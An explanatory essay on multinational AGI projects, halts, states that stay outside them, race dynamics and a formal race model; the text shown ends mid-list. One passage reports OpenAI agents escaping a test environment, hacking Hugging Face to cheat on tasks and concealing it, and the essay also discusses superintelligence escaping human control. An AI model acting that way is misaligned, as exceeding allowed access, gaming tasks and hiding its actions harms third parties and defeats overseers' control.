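# States that stay outside a joint AGI project, and whether the project then becomes one more racer

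## Joint projects, halts and the states that might stay outside

A joint AGI project is a programme in which several governments would together sponsor and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than leave it to competing companies and countries. Its supporters see it mainly as a way to end the race between developers, since states that build a technology together need not compete to build it first. The main alternative is a halt, an agreement under which no one, including its members, develops AI beyond a set limit. As of December 2026, both exist only as proposals.

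Joint projects and halts also both depend on who takes part. Only the United States and China can train the most capable models with their own chips and staff, and either might decline to join. A joint project would then still have a competitor, and it is unclear whether the project would remain better than a halt.

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

AGI is an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful work that people can do, at least as well and as cheaply. A system that writes software better than any engineer but cannot manage a building site does not qualify. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AGI can also do AI research and so help build its own successors. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo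 that argues for a joint project outside the two leading states, reports that many experts expect superhuman general AI within five to ten years, but adds that such claims are highly uncertain.

Since an executive order in September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for everything that others call artificial intelligence, as Tseng explained in The Epoch Times. A government dialogue on "super intelligence" is therefore a dialogue about AI in general.

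Alignment difficulty is how much time and work it takes to make a very capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on examples and feedback rather than programming it line by line. They then test the result, but a model can pass the tests and still behave differently elsewhere. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. They concealed what they were doing. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology in this episode.

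Nobody knows how hard alignment will be for systems much more capable than these. If developers can correct such faults in a few weeks, rushing does little harm. If the work takes years, a developer in a hurry may build a superintelligence that it cannot control.

### Why a race reduces care

The safety delay is the extra time a developer needs to build a system safely, including time to test and correct it, rather than as fast as it can. Suppose two developers are level and each has a safety delay of six months. If both accept the delay, neither falls behind and the first AGI is safe. If only one accepts it, that developer finishes six months behind the other, and the first AGI is unsafe. Each therefore has a reason to hurry whatever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer that neither hurried.

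Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in September 2026 Martin compared the situation of Anthropic and OpenAI to one. The heads of both companies had just called for slower progress, but neither company wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them another reason to keep going. For states, the incentive is military and economic advantage rather than share price. Abecassis and colleagues warn that states with the best AI could gain cyber weapons against which conventional defences are useless.

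The argument holds only if each developer would rather win with a risky system than lose to a rival that has one. Otherwise, a developer doesn't have a reason to hurry in every case. A government that fully believed an unaligned superintelligence would destroy its own country would gain nothing by finishing first, and it would slow down as soon as it could trust its rival to do the same. The danger comes largely from disagreement about how hard alignment is, since a government that thinks it is easy will hurry and can push a more worried rival to hurry too.

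A large lead weakens the pressure to race. The lead is the time the strongest outsider would need to reach the leader's present capability. A developer twelve months ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first if its rival does not speed up.

### Two ways to end the race

A joint project would end the race by putting the racers into one organisation. If every state able to build AGI were a member, nobody outside would be close behind, and the members could spend as long on safety as they thought necessary. Development would continue, so they could still expect new medicines, scientific results and economic growth.

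Proposals differ in membership and in how they treat non-members. In an exclusive project, members build AGI together and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. A leading coalition includes the current leader and aims to stay ahead of non-members. A middle-power project brings together states behind the frontier and leaves out the leading states. Abecassis and colleagues propose a middle-power project that would unite what they call "bridge powers", such as the European states, so that these states don't have to depend on American or Chinese systems.

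A halt would end the race by stopping everyone at the same level of capability. Members would give up the benefits of more capable systems, at least for a time, and in return nobody would have to finish AGI before researchers know how to align it. A halt is stricter than the "pacing" that several company heads called for in September 2026, which means slower improvement without a fixed limit. Martin attributes the preference for pacing to a collective fatalism in the industry. Many people there believe that if someone can invent the technology, someone eventually will, so they consider an indefinite pause impractical.

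If every capable state joins, a joint project seems to offer much of the safety of a halt with fewer sacrifices. The case for it is harder to make if one of them refuses.

### What a holdout is

A holdout is a state that openly declines to join an agreement, so it has no promise to break. Other states can also weaken an agreement. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Position | What the state does | Example |
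|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Openly declines to join | China refuses to sign and continues to train its own models in plain sight |
| Cheater | Joins, then secretly breaks the rules | A member trains a forbidden model in a data centre it never declared |
| Withdrawer | Joins, then openly leaves | The United States gives notice after three years and takes its chips and staff home |
| Latecomer | Declines at first, then joins | India stays out at the founding and signs two years later |
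| Host | Joins, but lets outsiders work on its territory | A Gulf state signs, while a foreign laboratory trains models in its data centres |

Each of these calls for a different response. Inspections are the natural remedy for a cheater, but they do little about a holdout, whose programme is already known and which has not agreed to admit inspectors. Members can accuse a cheater of breaking the agreement and punish it under its terms, but they can only put pressure on a holdout as they would on any other sovereign state. A withdrawer can be more dangerous than a holdout with the same resources, because it keeps what it learned inside the project. A latecomer does the same harm as a holdout until it joins, and the founders may have to offer it something to join.

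The host is the least obvious of these cases, and something close to an example already exists. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news aggregator's summary, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Singapore had signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI technology that same week, so a government's signature does not determine who uses the chips in its territory.

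A state that nobody has invited adds to the race just as a holdout does, but it isn't a holdout in the strict sense, because it hasn't refused an invitation and might accept one.

### Which states matter

Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, or compute, so a state's share of the world's compute is a rough guide to whether its refusal to join would matter. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. They also give counts for October 2025 in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The United States had 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies 79,000 between them. By this count, China had less than a quarter of American compute but about three times as much as those six states together.

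Abecassis and colleagues draw on Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogues AI supercomputers, so their figures cover only the large clusters that Epoch AI could identify. The figures predate the heavy spending of 2026. Counting chips by country does not show who uses them, since a company can rent chips abroad. Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. According to the blueprint, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best models while spending less than its American competitors.

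Even so, the two leading states are so far ahead of the rest that they would still lead if the estimates were quite wrong. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a single leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the cluster to run it about $20.6 billion. They doubt that any one bridge power could sustain a frontier programme on its own compute without something like a wartime economy. If Germany or Japan alone refused to join a joint project, it would therefore not become a serious competitor to the members, at least while the AI industry works as it does now.

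The blueprint's main claim is that a group of such states could reach the frontier together. The EU plans five "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips each by 2027, which would multiply the present European total. The argument about staff is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes everyone who was born elsewhere and now works for an American company, and they may not want to move back.

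How far China trails is harder to establish than how much compute it has, and the available estimates measure different things:

- Abecassis and colleagues state in one place that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by more than six months. Elsewhere in the same memo they give a lag of only three months for some open models on certain capabilities. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. They bear on China because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but they date from 2025.
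- President Trump claimed a lead of a year or more at the time of his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This is a politician's claim about his own country and not a measurement.
- Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported. This is an expert's judgement and he attached no number to it.

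Together, these suggest a lead of between a few months and a year, with little reason for confidence in either end of the range. None of them measures exactly the lead a joint project would have. Companies do not release their best systems immediately, so the gap between the laboratories' internal models may be larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones. Part of China's position may also come from fast following (copying, stealing or learning from the leader's work), so a project that kept its work secret might have a longer lead than comparisons of public models suggest.

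### Where things stand in December 2026

The two frontier states talk to each other about AI, but neither has agreed to slow down. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The White House published the results of their September summit in Washington in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist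 in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that, as a next step, the US and China expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, but he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination so that AI always remains under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, although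 VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

The United States wants such safeguards but also openly wants to win. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In May he had doubted there would be any talks if China were in front (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In Shenzhen Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The day after the meeting he told reporters that the two countries could build safeguards together and added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, 2026, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*). He also meant to keep advanced chips from China, though he conceded that China would develop its own if it could not buy them.

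Beijing speaks more warmly of cooperation. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), the spokesman called on all parties to develop AI jointly as an open technology, and opposed ideological dividing lines and technological blockades. He also spoke of coordinating development with security and of helping developing countries share in the benefits. These remarks are not an offer to slow down, nor do they show that China would place its laboratories under a joint project if someone proposed one. Given Trump's statements, the United States could as easily be the holdout.

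The closest thing to a new AI bloc is the San Francisco Declaration, a supply-chain agreement that the United States signed on 15 November 2026 with Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten take part in Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and supply-chain security that the State Department launched in December 2025. In the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted with the State Department's announcement, the signatories pledge to protect sensitive technologies together. They also plan working groups. The State Department proposes five, on policy, adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. The declaration creates neither a joint project nor a halt, because none of these subjects involves building a model together or limiting what anyone builds.

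China is outside the San Francisco Declaration, but not as a holdout that declined to sign. The text does not name China, and Tseng reports that it defines sensitive technologies partly by the harm that would follow if "hostile actors" acquired them. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, responded the next day that AI is a shared asset of humanity and that states should not form exclusive groupings. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), two writers for the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily were harsher, accusing the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. In July, China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

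## What a holdout takes away from a joint project

Suppose that a frontier state declines to join a joint project. The remaining states could build AGI together without it, or they could drop the project and press for a halt. The argument for dropping the project has five premises:

1. A joint project's chief advantage is time. With no competitor, the members can develop AGI slowly and stop when they find a fault.
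2. A holdout that could build AGI itself is a competitor.
3. A project with a competitor goes faster and takes less care.
4. If alignment is hard, a project that takes less care will probably cause a catastrophe.
5. Under a halt, nobody builds the dangerous system at all.

If all five are true, a capable holdout takes away the members' reason to prefer the project to a halt.

Researchers dispute several of these premises. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that members would have no reason to build if they lost the advantage of time. If a joint project has other advantages, even lesser ones, members could still have some reason to build.

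### Whether a holdout is a competitor

The claim that a capable holdout is a competitor has attracted the most criticism, mainly from people who doubt that China is trying to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), panellists cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. American firms often stress breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. Kyle Chan, a foreign policy fellow at the Brookings Institution, said on the New York Times podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that he finds it hard to speak of a race when the two countries have such different goals. According to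 *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh holds that there is currently no real race, and that private American organisations have used stories about one to attract resources and argue for lighter regulation.

These views concern what China wants today, which could change if its rivals started to build AGI together. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts a developer as racing if its main aim is to speed up its own work and so reach AGI faster than others. By that definition, a state can have excellent models without racing. A state that only follows is also less of a threat to a joint project than one that tries to overtake it, because a follower can't copy what the project hasn't built yet. The members could then develop AGI slowly, and the holdout would follow slowly behind them. But they would need to be confident that it would keep following,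 and its government could change its plans without telling them.

Doubts about China's intentions don't help if the holdout is the United States, whose president and treasury secretary both speak openly of winning.

A state could also refuse to join and still not build AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. The case for a moratorium is stronger when governments expect more harm from losing control of the technology. A government that feared losing control, but would not let foreigners oversee its laboratories, might stay outside a joint project and also choose not to build the technology at home.

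In other cases a holdout could do more harm than a competitor would. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and two co-authors warned in 2025 that an aggressive American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke China to retaliate, possibly with a cyberattack (Slashdot, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, adds that outsiders who fear the project will end up ruling the world may steal its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), take short cuts on safety or launch military strikes. Such outsiders could delay the project even if they never came close to building AGI.

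### Whether competition makes a project careless

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) explain in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* why a competitor would make developers less careful. Developers can make a system more capable and easier to sell by connecting it directly to the internet and giving it more compute. If they compete, those who do this will tend to beat those who don't, even if the resulting systems are less safe. The paper calls the disadvantage of using safer methods a "safety tax".

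Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against a race to AGI, applies this reasoning to states in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues against the "entente" strategy, in which a group of democracies scales up AI quickly to gain the upper hand. If the West does this, he says, it is virtually certain that China will do the same and that both sides will cut corners. Tegmark states this prediction more firmly than the evidence allows, because no government has yet run an AGI project against a rival. But if he is right, it is little comfort that China may not be racing now, because the coalition itself would start the race.

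Belfield (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a project of the United States and its allies would have a clear lead, which would reduce the pressure to race and leave time to test systems properly. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His main concern is an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He thinks being able to pause during such a period, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable.

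Belfield and MacAskill think that a distant rival does not cause haste, though they do not deny that a close one does. Whether a holdout makes the project hurry therefore depends on how far behind it is and how much time safety work takes. Even a twelve-month lead would not cover a three-year safety delay.

A joint project's lead over a holdout is also temporary. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, asks in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* what good it does to reach AGI a year or two before China and then stand by while China catches up. The project's members would have to use the lead while it lasted. They could finish the alignment work and share it, or negotiate with the holdout from a stronger position. They could also use their AGI to stop the holdout from building its own, but the holdout may expect this and act first.

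*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a US government project keep the option of abandoning the pursuit of a quick AGI if its leaders receive compelling evidence that they can't build one safely. But according to the same paper, the project's ultimate goal would probably be to reach AGI before America's adversaries. To stop, its leaders would have to give up that goal while a rival was still pursuing AGI. They might do so if the evidence were clear, but evidence about alignment rarely is, and leaders under pressure can interpret unclear test results as support for continuing.

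### What the argument assumes about alignment and halts

The premise about catastrophe applies only if alignment is hard. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes aligning systems smarter than humans as an open problem, which researchers may not solve before such systems arrive. But MacAskill now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, which is one reason he has become more hesitant about a joint project.

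*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* distinguishes three dangers for the United States: it could lose the race, provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or build a superintelligence that escapes human control. Defeat and war could happen even if alignment were easy and every AI system did what its developers intended. A holdout therefore makes a joint project more dangerous whether alignment is easy or hard, although the argument for a halt is much stronger if it is hard.

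The premise about halts is true only of a strict halt that everyone observes. Many proposals limit training compute. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving under such a limit because developers would still find better data and algorithms.

The comparison is also uneven because it assumes that a frontier state stays out of the project but joins the halt. A state that will not put its laboratories under joint control might accept a limit that applied equally to its rivals, since it would keep its laboratories and its secrets, but it might also refuse both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a halt, has the United States and China jointly leading the coalition, so it too depends on both frontier states.

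### Reasons to build together that do not depend on time

Time is only part of MacAskill's case for a joint project. He thinks that most of the gains come from a project that has a monopoly on the development of AGI, in law or in practice, and that makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, and compares it with three alternatives:

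| Alternative | Advantages of the joint project | Disadvantages of the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limits the power of any one country; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits formally; perhaps a longer lead, because countries pool their resources | More bureaucracy, which could let competitors overtake or lead to bad decisions; more people who might leak secrets |
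| Private firms under regulation | More likely to hold a monopoly, and so to have time for safety; better security | Concentrates power; less innovation |
| A UN-led global project | Easier to achieve; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; the Security Council cannot block it so easily | Weaker legitimacy; China is more likely to stay out, and may then race or clash with the members |

MacAskill thus already counts the absence of China as a cost. The other entries don't all suffer equally when a frontier state stays outside.

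The limit on any one country's power survives a holdout best, because the members impose it on one another. Forethought argues that after a large intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could have such an advantage over everyone else that it became, in effect, a world government. If a single country controlled the project, its leader could become a dictator over much more than that country. Other governments with a real say in the project could oppose this. In an interview summarised in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argues that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that every member of a coalition is unlikely to do so.

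A holdout weakens the members' ability to limit abuse of the project. Suppose that Japan and Germany suspect the American government of abusing the project and have the power to stop it. If nobody else is close to AGI, they lose little by using that power. If China is six months behind, stopping the project may let China take the lead, so they will probably tolerate more abuse before they act. The members also have no control over the holdout, so if it builds AGI first, the limits inside the project will matter much less.

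The members can also still share the profits and the use of the technology, and can still offer some of both to poorer states. The security benefit remains, and a holdout makes it more necessary. MacAskill thinks a joint project would be more secure than private firms, because governments would do more to protect it, but less secure than a US-only project, because it would have more participants. Belfield ranks the three in the same order, with a single government's project first, an allied project second and private companies last.

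How much legitimacy a joint project loses depends on which states refuse to join. New Zealand's absence would hardly matter, but without China the project would lack the consent of about a sixth of humanity, and Beijing could present it as a tool of American power. MacAskill concedes that his list of founding members leaves out most of the world's population, and he defends it only as perhaps the best that states could achieve.

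Several advantages of a joint project therefore remain even if it loses time, but they are mostly reasons to prefer it to other ways of building AGI. MacAskill's three alternatives all involve building AGI. A halt would also prevent an AI-enabled dictatorship, at least while it held, and there would be no new model weights to steal. Many states could agree to a halt together, so a joint project has no clear advantage in legitimacy either. Of the remaining advantages, only the benefits of AGI itself favour the project over a halt, and those benefits are the least certain if alignment is hard and the project has to hurry.

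The reasons for a joint project that still apply when a capable state stays out matter much more if halting AGI development is not an option. A government that can choose only between a national project, private companies and a coalition may reasonably choose the coalition, even if that state stays outside it.

### The exclusive project: MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues designed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The signatories would impose a moratorium on all other training runs above a set amount of compute. They would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). That was low even in 2023, since by Belfield's figures OpenAI had already used twenty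 times as much to train GPT-4.

MAGIC depends more on having time than any other design. Its researchers would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and look for ways to make them provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable systems; otherwise they would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs, however long that took.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that all states should be able to join MAGIC, and suggest that the United States and China could champion it. They explicitly set aside whether the moratorium is politically feasible. Members would stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that don't sign. This plan assumes that a state without foreign chips and equipment could not train a dangerous model. That is probably true of most states but doubtful for China, which already has a large stock of chips and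 is building its own.

The omission was easier to defend when Hausenloy and colleagues wrote their paper. A handful of American companies led the field, and national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries could have covered most advanced development. Hausenloy and colleagues hoped these moratoria would become the basis of a treaty.

If the worldwide moratorium held, MAGIC would have nobody to race. With a capable holdout, it would be in a worse position than a less cautious project, because Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the safer kinds of system they have in mind could not compete with today's opaque models trained on more compute. The members would have to let the holdout overtake them or give up the safer methods they founded the project to pursue.

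The five-premise argument therefore applies to MAGIC almost without change. MAGIC requires everyone outside the facility to stop, so it needs as much cooperation from outsiders as a halt does, and it is no less vulnerable if one of them refuses.

### The leading coalition: Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill calls his proposal "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents it mainly as unusually feasible and less likely to lead to catastrophe than a US-only project. The United States would run the project day to day, and the other members would have real influence over a few important decisions.

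The plan has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. He would encourage China to join later, but does not propose it as a founder because he presumes the United States would not accept that.

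Each country's voting power would match its share in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Later members could buy another 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", which can include non-members that follow certain rules. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

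China would gain little influence by joining on these terms. The founders together would hold 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else. China could not block one on its own even if it bought every share available to later members. A government that regards AI as a matter of national power would probably decline, so the members should plan for a holdout even after inviting China.

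Under MacAskill's plan, a non-member stays in good standing if it trains no model above 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission and does not attack the members. In return, it gets a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and promises to respect its sovereignty. A non-member that keeps training frontier models loses all AI-related trade with the members. China could therefore decline to join without becoming a competitor. The argument's second premise would be false for any holdout that accepted these terms.

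If China refused the bargain as well, the project would have to stay ahead. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is decisively ahead and can slow down at the crucial moments. Belfield puts GPT-4, trained in 2022, at 2×10²⁵ operations and thinks a run of 2×10²⁹ is possible by 2030, which is growth of about ten times every two years. At this pace, a run 3 times larger would come roughly one year early, and a run 10 times larger roughly two years early.

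One or two extra years would be a large gain if Finke is right that the American lead over China is now about seven months. But the estimate of one or two years is generous, because it counts only compute and assumes that China would not respond by enlarging its own runs. Some progress comes from better algorithms and data, which a holdout can copy or discover.

The cost is even harder to estimate. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if trends continue, and doubts that governments would find ten trillion for a single project. He concludes that the project should start early, while larger runs are still affordable. Abecassis and colleagues project a cost of $6.6 billion for 2028, which would grow to about $38 billion by 2030 at their assumed rate of 2.4 times a year. A coalition could easily pay ten times $38 billion, but not ten times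 MacAskill's estimate. Whether it can outspend a holdout depends largely on which estimate is more accurate.

If China keeps training, Intelsat for AGI is a racer from its first day. It would speed up to be ahead of its competitors, which is close to the definition in *Against racing to AGI*, though it would intend to stop racing later. MacAskill accepts that the larger runs would bring AGI forward, but thinks more control over when to start and stop is worth it. The plan could work if the lead were longer than the safety delay and the members used it. Otherwise, they would have brought the dangerous system forward and given the holdout a reason to hurry.

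The decision to slow down would also rest mostly with Washington. MacAskill's draft treaty does not include the speed of development among the major decisions. A responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards required as models become more capable, would need two-thirds of the votes, and all the founders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Within these limits, the United States could choose the pace alone, and it is the member with the most to lose if China catches up.

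### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's partnership is an earlier plan of the same type. The United States would lead, with allies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and private companies would do much of the work. Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared costs with the United States and got limited access to the technology. The allies would have no formal votes here either. Belfield expects Washington to consult them and then decide, so they would have less power to restrain it than the founders of Intelsat for AGI would.

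China would be outside because the members did not want it in. Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, and that including an adversary would create an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft.

Belfield expects restrictions on chips to keep China away from the frontier. He reasons that a state that cannot win the race must accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten coercion such as cyberattacks and blockades. He hopes to make an agreement more attractive by letting outsiders monitor parts of the project. He also expects a partnership to alarm China less than a purely American project would, because the United States could hardly persuade its allies in secret to join a surprise attack.

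The partnership would compete from the start. Belfield counts it as an advantage that the United States and its allies would be the first to gain economically and strategically from advanced AI. He thinks their lead would be large enough that they would not have to hurry, and in 2024 he could hope that chip restrictions would widen it. In 2026 the lead is seven months, which is short for a project meant to take its time. The restrictions may still have helped, since the lead might have been smaller without them. Pooling the allies' resources might lengthen the lead.

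### The middle-power project: the bridge-power blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues place both frontier states, the United States and China, outside their project from the beginning. They assume that both will continue to build more capable systems and may restrict other countries' access to them. That fear became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. Allied countries lost access to it because of a domestic American concern about cybersecurity. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, reports that Washington did not seriously consider the effect on its allies.

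The joint project that Abecassis and colleagues propose would start behind two competitors, so its members would have no lead that gave them time for safety work. Abecassis and colleagues instead claim that members would gain secure access to AI, protection from foreign pressure and more weight in negotiations about AI rules. They aim for the project to reach the frontier and then track or even surpass it, but add that it need not dominate the frontier to be useful.

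The first premise of the argument for a halt is therefore false in this case, because a project that never expected a monopoly loses nothing when the United States and China stay out. Its members also could not bring about a halt, since giving up their own plans would not stop the two leaders. They can realistically either build together or depend on others.

The project could still make the race worse for everyone else. If it succeeded, the United States and China would each have one more rival, and an agreement between the two would no longer cover every state at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a responsible project would encourage better practice elsewhere, because developers compete for researchers and many researchers prefer to work responsibly. But they also warn that time is running out and that governments must act quickly, which does not fit a project that plans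 to take its time.

Whether the project would be a racer from its first day depends on how it tried to catch up. *Capability club*, the European Council on Foreign Relations' proposal for an alliance of middle powers, suggests avoiding a direct contest by betting on alternative approaches, such as AI for robots, that may need less money. Abecassis and colleagues also favour selective bets. Leicht thinks that a country that really needs its own frontier AI must compete by the methods that already work, whatever the cost, and that anything less is just for show. He doubts that middle powers are set up to do this. A project that used those methods would have to race, while one that relied on alternative approaches might not have to but might also never reach the frontier.

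So far, the middle powers have taken the cheaper option. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats all twenty as having no frontier developer at the end of July 2026. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). LawZero is a non-profit laboratory founded by Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the blueprint. It aims to build AI that predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own.

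On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reported that the first phase is expected to mobilise more than a billion euros, some of it as computing time and engineering support. Researchers will work mainly on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science, rather than chatbots. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million graphics-processor hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. Each of the EU's large data centres is planned to have 100,000 or more.

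The laboratory is the nearest thing to a middle-power project that governments have started, and it is too small to be a racer. The language around it is more ambitious. Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) reported that eight large European companies promised joint AI projects at the same time, and that President Emmanuel Macron said Europe could win the race and wanted to. Europe also still depends on American technology. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* reported Leicht's point that, even with a separate agreement giving Canadian researchers access to European supercomputers, Europeans and Canadians continue to rely on the United States, where companies are building clusters that draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces.

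Middle powers may gain from threatening to build their own AGI project even if they never finish it. Germany, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom could all join such a project, and they are also founding members of Intelsat for AGI. MacAskill lists a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", among the threats such countries could use to persuade the United States to share control. Abecassis and colleagues likewise describe their models as useful leverage in future negotiations. The threat would work only if Washington believed these countries could become serious competitors, so to win a place in the joint project, they would have to prepare for the race it is meant to end.

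## How an outside rival changes the project's pace

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to work out how much care a developer takes when a rival is close behind. The model is about competing teams of developers, but the teams can equally be a joint project and a state that stays outside it.

### A model of the race

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

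A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the project and the holdout know each other's capability, and that the project is ahead by D. The project's level of safety then follows in five steps:

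1. To finish first, the holdout must choose a level of safety just below s − D.
2. If it does, its AI works with a probability of about s − D, so that is its expected payoff.
3. If it accepts second place, the project's AI works with probability s, and in that case the holdout gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
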